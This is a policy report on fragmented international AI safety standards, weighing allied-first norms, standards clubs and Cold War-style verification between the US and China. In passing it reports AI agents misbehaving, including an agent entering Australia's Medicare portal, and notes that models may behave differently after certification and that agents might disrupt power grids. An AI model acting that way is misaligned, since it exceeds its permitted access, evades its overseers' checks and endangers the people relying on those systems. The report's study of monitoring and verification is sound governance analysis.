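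Larger estimates are for a much broader economic break. The IMF (2023) estimated that greater trade restrictions could cut world output by up to 7 percent in the long term. Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues (2021), in *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, found that many economies could lose about 5 percent of GDP if rival powers almost stopped trading high-tech goods. They did not model incompatible standards, but they expected such standards to make a break harder to reverse.

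The models behind these percentages count lost trade and productivity but leave out accidents, misuse and dangerous AI capabilities, so the percentages shouldn't be treated as the full cost of having two AI safety standards. A separate Chinese safety test could barely reduce GDP and still leave both countries worse informed about a serious risk. A costly set of rules could also be worth having if it prevented a disaster.

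### Countries outside both groups

Cerdeiro and colleagues' model is more useful for showing why smaller countries don't want to choose sides. In one version, the United States and China stop trading high-tech goods with each other, but other countries can still trade with both. In another, each country has to join the side it trades with most and can trade these goods only within that group. The figures show the long-term change in output from only one of the model's effects, the less efficient division of production among industries and countries.

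| Country | Free to trade with both | Has to join one side |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.0% | −3.3% |
| South Korea | +0.1% | −2.0% |
| Malaysia | +0.4% | −1.5% |
| Vietnam | 0.0% | −0.6% |
| Mexico | +0.4% | +0.8% |

Malaysia gains a little from selling to both sides and loses if it has to pick one. Mexico does better if it has to pick, because it trades mostly with the United States and would face less competition there. Different AI standards alone would have much smaller effects, but countries like Malaysia would still have reason to avoid committing to one side.

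Countries already face some pressure to choose between the United States and China. In July 2025 Donald Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American AI technology, and one of its stated aims was for other countries to adopt American standards. China offers training and technology through WAICO. So far neither country has required exclusive loyalty.

Some poorer countries hold a cheaper class of ISO membership, which normally lets them observe but not vote. Full members must still pay for their experts' travel. As an invented example, suppose a country sends two experts to two meetings a year, at $4,000 per person for each trip. That costs $16,000 a year, or $96,000 if it does the same in six forums, not counting salaries. A small standards agency could easily be unable to afford the larger sum. The experts' absence may also leave their workplace with few people who know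 the subject.

When countries can't attend a forum, the others may leave out their concerns. Okolo and Raji describe the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which lists environmental damage and threats to African values and indigenous knowledge among the main risks. The strategy is non-binding, and only about 13 African countries had AI strategies or draft policies of their own by mid-2025. A government with these priorities has little reason to rely on one forum. It may go to one for testing methods, another for training and a third for votes on a subject the first two don't cover.

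### Recognising and translating results

When the United States complained about Chinese certification in 2009, it suggested using an arrangement run by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). Under this arrangement, a national body checks that a laboratory is competent to run a particular test. Accreditation bodies from other countries check the national body, and all members then treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. This allows a regulator to accept a foreign laboratory's results but doesn't require it to. China's accreditation body already belongs to the arrangement, so its use depends largely on whether regulators are willing.

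Accreditation only works for a test that laboratories can describe and repeat. Participants in Tanner and colleagues' meeting thought mutual recognition of AI assessments would need common terms, benchmarks and procedures. These conditions are achievable for many ordinary tests of accuracy or reliability, but not for tests of whether an AI system can help with biological weapons, because laboratories keep the most sensitive questions secret and governments may not want a rival to know what their evaluators look for.

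Governments can also map one set of standards onto another without recognising each other's laboratories. The map shows which requirements match, so a company that has met one set knows what it still has to do to meet the other. Participants in the same meeting proposed maps linking national frameworks to the G7 code, ISO/IEC 42001 and the US government's risk management framework. One participant warned against pretending that such maps can settle legal differences. Even if engineers agree on what "refusal rate" means, for example, governments still have to choose whether a chatbot should refuse a political question.

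Wasi and colleagues propose automating the translation between standards with a machine-readable file that would accompany each AI system and record its bias, its energy use and the origin of its data in a standard format. Each government would apply its own limits to the same numbers. Public buyers could require the file, as US agencies did with lists of software components.

The proposal would reduce paperwork, but none of its three main subjects covers whether a model can help with a cyberattack or escape human control. Wasi and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may behave differently after certification when it receives unfamiliar requests, so a file that only repeats old test results would spread outdated information faster.

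### When several forums are better than one

A single global body would avoid much of this work but would bring other problems. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of trade, environmental and security agreements to compare central institutions with looser groups of separate ones.

Large groups tend to negotiate slowly. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 percent. The trade round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to reach cuts of 38 percent. If a central institution fails, the failure can also affect everything it governs. Companies can concentrate their lobbying on it, and its rules may stay in force long after they stop working. With several institutions, one can try an approach while others watch, and if one fails, the rest remain in place.

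Cihon and colleagues also describe the drawbacks of fragmentation. From 1987, the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of certain replacement chemicals that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so one environmental agreement worked against another. Governments can move an issue to whichever forum suits them, and the United States has done this most successfully. Poorer countries struggle to attend every forum. Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central body could be best and a badly designed one worst, and they recommend watching whether the existing institutions conflict, coordinate and fill gaps. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* goes further and argues for embracing fragmentation.

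For safety rules, a lot depends on what happens when forums disagree. Suppose each of three testing bodies has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous fault, and their mistakes are independent. If a warning from any one of them is enough to stop a release, the fault gets through only when all three miss it:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent

If the developer needs approval from only one body and can choose which, the fault gets through whenever at least one misses it:

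1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.488, or about 49 percent

A single body would miss it 20 percent of the time. Three bodies are far safer than one if they share their warnings and act on them, but far more dangerous if developers can choose whichever body approves them. The safety gained from having three shrinks if they all use the same software or AI judge.

Competition between forums works well for testing methods, since a poor method can be replaced and a good one copied. It works badly for deciding whether to release an open-weight model, because a developer that fails a test in one country could release the weights from another. Separate tests help with that decision only if the governments have agreed beforehand that a serious warning from one of them will at least delay the release until the others have investigated.

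## The case for setting norms among allies first

Governments that share intelligence and defend one another have practice acting on each other's warnings. Some officials, company leaders and analysts therefore want the United States and its partners to write the norms for frontier AI first. They fear that if China takes part from the start, the rules will come too late, be too weak or serve the Chinese state's interests.

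### What supporters propose

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats standards as something the leading country wins. Its introduction, reprinted with comments in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), predicts that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". A later section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies names the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), among others. It objects to burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct and Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, reads this as a call for the United States to participate actively in these bodies, since China may fill the void if it doesn't.

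Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, proposed a more detailed version of the idea in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). A coalition of democracies would coordinate safety rules, share advanced chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. It would start with "ideologically aligned democracies" and then admit other countries prepared to meet its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

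Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) turned this into three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". The steps can overlap. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would begin talks with China on narrow subjects, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and compulsory testing before release. He wants to include China eventually, but on terms set by democracies. Anthropic would profit from rules that hold back its Chinese competitors, so its arguments need support from independent evidence.

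Other supporters argue from China's motives. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, from an Australian security think tank, describes China's efforts as largely self-serving and urges democracies to strengthen their own rules before China writes the global ones. It quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who thinks China promotes openness because it still needs foreign models, chips and talent. But the article also notes that China and Russia won few supporters for the treaty on space weapons they proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014. If China often fails to get its rules accepted, democracies have less need to hurry.

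### Rejecting global governance altogether

The US government's wider position is easy to confuse with the case for setting norms among allies first. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that governance "must be local". He offered other countries American technology, finance and technical volunteers, and argued that a focus on speculative risks keeps developing countries out of the AI economy (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In September, he told the UN Security Council that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme of control", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, made a similar case in June and favoured partnerships among free-market economies (IANS, *US rejects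 global AI governance*, 2026).

People who want to set norms among allies first agree with universalists that shared rules are useful, but disagree about the order in which countries should join. Kratsios, by contrast, objects to shared rules that constrain what a country can build. Amodei would see a binding safety test agreed by the G7 as progress, while Kratsios would probably see it as another layer of bureaucracy.

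The two views overlap because both favour American technology and distrust Chinese influence. The administration also accepts some cooperation. It supports industry-led standards for AI agents and endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) infers from that endorsement that the administration may support voluntary arrangements. But critics doubt that it wants allies to help write any standards. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) makes this criticism in its title. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomes the aim of countering China but finds that the plan mostly treats partners as buyers or obstacles. Setting an allied standard requires US consent, which at the end of 2026 is harder to achieve than excluding China.

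### Speed and depth

In theory, small groups agree faster and on more demanding rules. In the trade talks that Cihon and colleagues compared, the larger group took much longer, but it also negotiated over services and patents, so its size explains only part of the delay. In AI, the G7 began its Hiroshima process in May 2023 and published a code of conduct that October, while an ISO standard can take three years.

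*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) gives the theoretical reason why small groups can agree on stricter rules. Suppose five governments would accept at most 10, 9, 8, 3 and 2 compulsory tests before a company releases a model. If all five must accept the same rule, it can require only two tests, or ten in total across the five countries. The first three alone could agree on eight tests each, or 24 in total. They could then admit the other two once those governments were ready for the stricter rule, instead of letting them weaken it at the start.

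Gilligan (2004) replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that this conflict depends on everyone having the same obligations. If each of the five countries commits to its own maximum, all can belong from the beginning and the total is 32. A large group therefore does not have to choose the weakest rule for everyone, although different obligations are harder to negotiate and police. The total is also the wrong measure if one of the reluctant countries is about to release a dangerous open-weight model.

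Allied groups have also made only modest progress toward deeper standards. The G7 code is voluntary. NAAIMES, the allied testing network, has left the hardest questions about severe risks open, and when an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal, its members had no common reporting rule. They also disagree about how much to regulate. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) share the worry about Chinese influence but consider neither the Chinese nor the European approach friendly to American companies. Leaving China out removes one disagreement, but probably doesn't resolve the one that has held the allies back.

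### Censorship and surveillance in a standard

Chinese rules show how a technical requirement can serve political aims. Under TC260's requirements for chatbots, a developer must reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of a sample contains "illegal and negative" information. The developer must also suspend users who repeatedly try to get forbidden answers. Wong and Fedasiuk point out that DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the killing of protesters in Beijing on 4 June 1989 and repeat official positions on Taiwan. Some of this behavior remains when people run the models on their own computers, because the developer has already shaped the training data.

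If another country copied these rules, Chinese products would already comply. An American company would have to leave the market or build a censored version and accept the damage to its reputation from suppressing lawful questions. Google faced a similar choice in China, where it censored its search engine from 2006 until it withdrew in 2010.

The clearest example in an international body comes from the ITU. In 2019 the *Financial Times* obtained documents showing that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards there for facial recognition and video monitoring. IAPP's *Chinese tech companies forming UN facial-recognition standards* reports that one draft required systems to store detected facial features in a database, and suggested uses such as checking staff attendance and police work in public places. ITU standards are voluntary, but South China Morning Post's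 *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* notes that developing countries often adopt them as policy. A government with few specialists could therefore adopt a police database because a supplier's engineers had included it in the standard.

Supporters of allied norms are right that this can happen. But Peterson and Hoffman (2022) describe international standard-setting as a vacuum in which only Chinese companies were proposing facial recognition standards at the ITU. Western companies and governments could have submitted competing drafts or sent experts to object to the Chinese ones. Forming a separate allied group would not have stopped the ITU from working on the Chinese drafts without them.

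Chinese rules also spread through equipment sales, which no standards committee controls. According to Wong and Fedasiuk, Chinese companies have invested in or won contracts for more than $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017, and China has announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia. Wong and Fedasiuk conclude that the United States should compete inside international bodies instead of working only with like-minded partners. A standard limited to severe misuse and loss of control would also exclude rules on political content.

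### China's weight at ISO and IEC

The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) draws on more than two decades of records and finds that China is now the most active participant across ISO and IEC, the bodies that write most international standards. The number of leadership posts it holds in their technical committees has grown by a factor of five to 17, depending on the measure, and it has passed the major Western powers. The US share of these posts has stagnated or fallen.

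Holding more posts is not in itself undue influence. The same study compares each country's role in the two bodies with its economic growth and innovation output, and finds that China's rise mostly reflects both. European countries have more weight than their innovation would predict. The study finds that any capture or distortion is "yet to become apparent", though it could emerge later. Carnegie similarly said in 2021 that the extent of Chinese manipulation was largely unknown.

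Chinese authorities reported 505 proposals to ISO and IEC in 2025, many related to AI and the internet, and Chinese organisations tried to lead work on 285 international standards, considerably more than in 2024. Wong and Fedasiuk cite these numbers as a reason for concern but admit that experts disagree about whether they reflect real skill or an effort to increase the count. China has rewarded quantity by offering companies subsidies or tax credits for submitting proposals or sending experts.

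A better test would be how often committees approve Chinese proposals over the objections of most other experts, and whether users later find the standards worse. The counts of posts and proposals measure neither. In SC 42, the AI committee, China has one vote and needs dozens of others to pass a draft. The data therefore support sending more Western experts to these meetings, but give little reason to move the work somewhere China cannot attend.

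### What cooperation can give away

A rival can learn how to build stronger systems from joint safety work. For example, the careful instructions that raised the American team's reading score in the 2024 pilot would help anyone who wanted more useful work from a model. A detailed test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack reveals even more, since evaluators have to know which steps are difficult and which tools help. The help that Loral's engineers gave China after the 1996 rocket crash is a historical example of this risk.

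A government should compare this risk with what rivals can learn anyway. They can read published papers, download open-weight models and pay for access to most commercial ones. Companies are restricting some of this access. Anthropic told the US Senate in December 2025 that it had cut off companies majority-owned from China or other restricted countries, wherever they are based (Chhabra 2025). But leaving China out of a meeting on incident reports would protect very little, because knowing the deadline for warning a victim would not help anyone build a more capable model.

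The argument is much stronger for tests of dangerous capabilities than for definitions or reporting rules. It supports keeping some test questions secret, even from friendly governments that don't need them, but it doesn't justify letting allies alone set all safety norms.

### Distillation and the question of compliance

Supporters of allied norms also doubt that China would keep an agreement. Chhabra, testifying on Anthropic's behalf, said the Chinese Communist Party wants control of the most important technologies and does not seek coexistence. A dispute over distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) has become the main evidence about how Chinese developers behave.

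A developer that wants to distil a foreign model opens many accounts, sends the model large numbers of questions, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is cheaper than working out independently how to produce them, though the developer still needs chips and a good model to start from. The copied answers may pass on a skill without the original model's safeguards. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and developers commonly distil their own models into smaller ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

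In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China denies wrongdoing, and in talks in July its officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026).

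Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Everyone quoted has an interest in the answer. Blocking distillation would lengthen the American lead if it explains most of the progress, but otherwise Chinese developers would keep up without it.

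The accusations, if true, show that some Chinese companies will break another company's terms when doing so is profitable, and that their government has not stopped them. They are weaker evidence about whether China would keep a treaty, because China had never promised to prevent distillation. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a better case because China did agree to it.

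China had agreed to end production of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that worldwide emissions were rising again. Rigby and colleagues (*Nature*, 2019) used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly two provinces. China inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and by 2019 the emissions had fallen back. Factories had broken the rules for several years, so the doubts about compliance are reasonable. But outsiders detected the violation without China's permission, and China responded. An AI agreement would need a comparable way to detect violations.

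Chinese negotiators can raise the same objection about the United States, which has left the Paris climate agreement twice. The objection also applies to an agreement among allies, since a new American president can abandon a promise to Japan as easily as one to China.

### Whether a lead protects better than an agreement

Some supporters would rather rely on American superiority than on signed agreements. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 paper that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape its rules, and that their advantage in computing power enables them to lead. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the American lead to give the United States more time to manage risks and a stronger negotiating position. This fits the race model, in which a team takes more precautions when it is further ahead.

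*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow development only by as much as their lead. If that lead is six months and the next safety problem takes four months to solve, they can solve it and still be ahead. If it takes three years, the lead covers one-sixth of the time. Amodei hopes that export controls and better security will widen the gap over the next three to five years. For now, the gap may be shrinking. In December 2026, the technology writer Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public American ones.

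Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and to resume racing only if negotiations fail. Lifland's disagreement with Amodei depends mainly on how long the safety work will take, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

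Another problem, according to Bauschard, is that supporters seldom specify what the lead consists of. One country may have the best model for mathematics while the other has more factory robots and power stations. A general ranking is little help in judging who could defend against an attack. Bauschard also cites a 2025 report that warned China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage. That is speculation about Chinese decisions, but it means that China could see a lead large enough to reassure the United States as an emergency.

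A lead doesn't remove the risks that American developers create themselves, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Fist and colleagues recommend developing ways to verify agreements and keeping international cooperation possible while the United States extends its lead. They don't treat the lead as a substitute for agreements, and they think it is most valuable if somebody uses it to get one.

### Groups that start small and let others in

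The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for this approach, though an imperfect one. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it in September 1987. It could take effect once 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals had ratified it, so the founders did not have to wait for everyone. Members agreed to stop buying these chemicals from non-members, which gave outside producers a reason to join. They could exempt a non-member that proved it was following the same limits.

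China and India stayed out at first, because replacing the chemicals was expensive and rich countries had caused most of the damage. In London in 1990, members agreed to create a fund of $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if both countries joined. Poorer countries also had ten extra years to meet the limits. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the UN had ratified the treaty.

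But the founders never shut China out. The negotiations were open and held under the United Nations, and the group was small because many countries chose to wait. Chemical companies were also close to having substitutes, which made the limits cheaper to meet. The case shows that a few countries can start without the rest and use trade restrictions to get them to join, but it doesn't show that excluding a rival from the drafting makes it more willing to sign.

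*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) used simulations to test whether penalties for non-members help sustain agreements to put a price on carbon emissions. Without penalties, only agreements that required very little were stable, because each country preferred to benefit from the others' efforts. When members charged a small tariff on all imports from non-members, a large group making substantial cuts became stable. It was harder to get countries to join when the required carbon price was high.

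The same idea changes the joining game from the discussion of rival institutions. There, country B earned 1 if it adopted A's standard without a say and 1.5 alone, so it stayed out. Suppose A now offers members a benefit b and imposes a cost x on outsiders. B joins if

1 + b > 1.5 − x, so b + x > 0.5

where b is the benefit of membership to B and x is the cost to B of staying outside. If A gives members easier access to its market, this might be worth 0.6 to B and cost A only 0.2. B joins, and A gets 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, more than the 2.5 it would get by letting B help write the standard. A club can therefore do better for its founders than either simple exclusion or inclusion. The result depends on B not retaliating, though, and on B having no rival club that makes up for the loss. China has the means to do both.

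*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed such a club for AI. A new international organisation would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions, meaning countries or other territories that regulate AI, instead of individual companies. It would check whether a government had suitable rules and enforced them. Participating countries would refuse imports of products made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. A country could regulate in its own way as long as it met the minimum.

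The proposal borrows partly from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 set up FATF in 1989 with 16 members. In 2000 it began to publish a list of countries that did not cooperate, including Russia, to warn banks to be careful with them. By 2006 it had removed every country from the list after reforms, and it admitted China as a member in 2007. Most of the world now follows its standards, at least formally. But governments have become good at passing the required laws while still catching few money launderers, and poor countries have complained that they pay to follow rules they had no part in writing.

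Certifying compliance with AI rules would have similar weaknesses and some new ones. Customs officers can inspect a container of chemicals, but they cannot easily tell whether a foreign company used an uncertified model to design a car. Customers can also download a model without a border check. Chips are easier to control, so access to them is probably the strongest incentive a group of allies could offer.

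### A first step or a barrier

The design of an allied standard determines whether it can grow.

| Choice | First step | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for entry | Published requirements that any government can meet | Invitation, or a general test of shared values |
| Subject | Severe misuse, loss of control and incidents | Safety together with trade, defence and political aims |
| Costs for outsiders | End when the outsider complies | Continue whatever the outsider does |
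| Later changes | New members help decide them | Founders keep control |
| Text | Public, and suitable for adoption by ISO and IEC | Available only to members |

NAAIMES already does well on the last row because it publishes its guidance. But Guey and colleagues classify it as a group based on shared values, and it has published no membership requirements that a Chinese institute wanting to join could work to meet. Members could write a list of requirements, including technical competence, protection of confidential tests and prompt reporting of accidents.

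American chip controls currently fail the third test. China cannot get advanced chips by testing its models more carefully, so the controls may slow its developers but give them no reason to adopt a safety standard. To use chips as an incentive, an allied group would have to offer to relax at least some controls in return for specific, verified steps. Officials who support the controls for military reasons would probably refuse.

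Amodei's coalition is open to any country in principle, but members would also have to reject AI-powered repression and join in mutual defence. China could run every safety test and still be ineligible unless it changed how it governs. That condition is defensible, because chips that improve safety testing can also improve surveillance. But it makes the coalition a political and military alliance, which can hardly expect the state it opposes to adopt its rules. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* calling Amodei's September plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

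Allies could avoid much of this by keeping their defence cooperation and chip policy among themselves and putting the safety standard under a separate body whose only entry conditions concern safety. They could start that body without China, as the ozone treaty did, and publish from the first day what China would have to do to join.

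## Safety agreements that rivals can make without trusting each other

China may never join a standard that democracies wrote, and some dangers need to be addressed before it decides. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem during the Cold War. They had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other, yet they worked together on a few ways to prevent accidents and misunderstandings. They chose work in which each side gained from the other's safety or could check the other's claims, so neither had to trust the other much.

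### Why rivals cooperate

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes several reasons for rivals to work together on important technology. Some risks cross borders, so no country can manage them alone. A country may also give its rival a safety device because an accident on the other side would hurt both. Rivals may want to make each other more predictable, as members of the Open Skies Treaty did by letting one another fly unarmed planes overhead with sensors of an agreed resolution. Some projects, such as the International Space Station, cost too much for one country. Cost is probably the weakest of these reasons to cooperate on AI safety, because the United States and China can each afford their own research.

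### Locks for the other side's weapons

Around 1960, the United States kept nuclear bombs at allied air bases in Europe, some already mounted on allied planes. Little more than an American sentry guarded them against unauthorized use. In response, American engineers developed the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe.

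The United States also shared the basic lock designs with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both countries could see the benefit of preventing an accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Soviet engineers could build their own version, so they did not have to worry about hidden faults in an American device.

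The Americans had no way to check whether the Soviet Union installed such locks on its nuclear weapons, but they lost little if it didn't. Sharing became harder as the locks became more sophisticated and more closely tied to the design of the weapon. According to a 2007 *New York Times* report, the Clinton administration declined to give the locks to China in the early 1990s because China might learn too much about American weapons from them. This is a reason to share simple AI safety methods early, before they become part of a company's most valuable systems.

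### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The United States did not ratify it until 1990, mainly because American officials doubted that they could tell whether a Soviet test was over the limit.

The doubt was partly about geology. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the waves it sends through the ground, and the rock under the Nevada test site absorbs more of that energy than the rock under Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site. A 150-kiloton explosion registers at about magnitude 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at Semipalatinsk. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test would estimate its size at more than 400 kilotons, which would look like a serious violation.

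The United States preferred to measure an explosion's power on site. Engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads. How fast the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion is. Soviet officials favoured seismic measurement, which did not require foreigners at the test site.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the two countries tried both methods on two explosions. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each side could compare the methods and see what the other's equipment revealed. In 1990 they agreed on new verification rules that allowed both methods for large tests, and the treaty took effect that December.

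Political conditions favored the experiment. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted arms control, and private American scientists working with the Soviet Academy of Sciences had already installed seismometers near Semipalatinsk in 1986. The experiment therefore removed a technical obstacle for governments that already wanted an agreement.

The United States and China could test an agreed method for checking how much computing power a developer has used. An American and a Chinese laboratory would each train a harmless model with a known amount of computing power, and visitors from the other country would use the method to estimate that amount. The two governments could find out whether the method works, and what else it reveals about the data centre, before they put it in a treaty.

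### Nuclear operators after Chernobyl

Nuclear plant operators also had to deal with rivals' accidents. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. Almost all commercial nuclear plant operators now belong to it. Experts from other members visit a plant for a few weeks, watch its staff at work and give the operator their findings in confidence. Members also share reports of faults and near misses.

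Confidentiality makes operators more willing to admit problems, but it also prevents the public from seeing whether they have fixed them. TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was a WANO member when a tsunami caused meltdowns there in 2011. WANO made its reviews more frequent afterward. Its history is better evidence that rivals will share safety lessons than that sharing them is enough.

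AI developers could fairly easily share fault reports as nuclear plants do. American and Chinese companies have both had agents misbehave and disclosed it late. Visiting one another's laboratories would be much harder, because AI companies compete for the same customers and most nuclear plants do not.

### Four risks and four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues ask which AI safety work is most like the early nuclear locks, useful to both sides and unlikely to give much away. They consider four risks of cooperating with a rival:

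- the work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways
- it could help the rival catch up or move ahead
- it could reveal secrets about something else, such as the weak points of a power grid
- it could give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

They then examine four kinds of work. The table condenses their discussion.

| Work | More capable AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Other secrets | Chance to do harm |
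|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about a system or data centre | Unlikely for most methods | Small if both sides already know what they are checking | A real concern when inspectors enter data centres | Hidden back doors, which open development makes easier to find |
| Protocols: agreed procedures, definitions and safety frameworks | Very low | Minimal | Low if the text avoids security details | No direct access to systems, but countries may bend the rules in their favour |
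| Infrastructure: shared computers and research software | Possible, though much already exists | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Depends on what the partners build on | High, because people can misuse computing power |
| Evaluations: methods for testing models | Mostly indirect | Serious for techniques that bring out a model's full ability | Serious for hacking or weapons tests | Low for a shared question set, higher for joint access to a model |

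Verification and protocols are the safest areas for rivals to work on together. Verification checks a claim somebody has already made and does not have to uncover anything new about a model. A protocol mostly records what all parties already know. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against working on the other two areas, and point out that some evaluation work is also fairly safe, such as checking whether test questions have leaked into a model's training data.

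These ratings are expert judgements of the risks of cooperation and do not cover its benefits. Some verification methods are also far from ready. For example, nobody can yet prove mathematically that a large language model meets its specification in open-ended situations. A joint project on the safest subject may therefore take years to produce anything useful.

NAAIMES, the allied testing network, has worked mostly on evaluations, which makes sense among governments that trust one another. Judging by the ratings, the United States and China would do better to start with definitions, reporting rules and ways of checking claims.

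### Two projects put through the framework

A common form for reporting AI incidents is a suitable project for the United States and China. It would have fields for the time of the incident, the systems affected, whether the AI is still running and whom to call. The form would not help either country build more capable models, and neither would need access to the other's models. A completed form might reveal a weakness in the victim's systems, so the sender should give those details only to the victim. One country could still push for a definition of "incident" that excludes its own most frequent accidents, but the other would see the wording before it agreed.

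If the two countries jointly tested whether AI agents can shut down a power grid, the test would not directly make AI more capable, but it would give developers a target to improve towards. The American team would also have to reveal its prompting techniques and tools, which a Chinese developer could use. A realistic test would require knowledge of how a grid works and where it is vulnerable. If the partners shared a test system, either could tamper with it or copy the successful attacks. On most counts, the project is a poor candidate for cooperation, although both countries have good reason to worry about the danger.

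Instead of testing models together, each government could run the test alone and tell the other only whether a model had crossed an agreed line. Neither side could be sure that the other had run a serious test, though. Verifiable audits, which let outsiders confirm that reported results are accurate, would help with that, and they are among the verification methods that Bucknall and colleagues recommend for joint research. The governments could also jointly test the software that monitors agents, which Bucknall and colleagues consider less risky than jointly testing the models themselves.

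### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024) reports that about nine officials from each side took part. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US AI Safety Institute, gave a long presentation on measurement, transparency and monitoring. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about export controls. The two sides reached no concrete agreement and did not schedule another meeting.

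That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. Bucknall and colleagues write that the leaders also agreed not to integrate AI into nuclear command systems, but the American text would still allow a country to use AI to interpret radar signals or recommend a response, as long as a person made the final decision.

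Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). The dialogue began in September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the dialogue took place under the two countries' trade consultations. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

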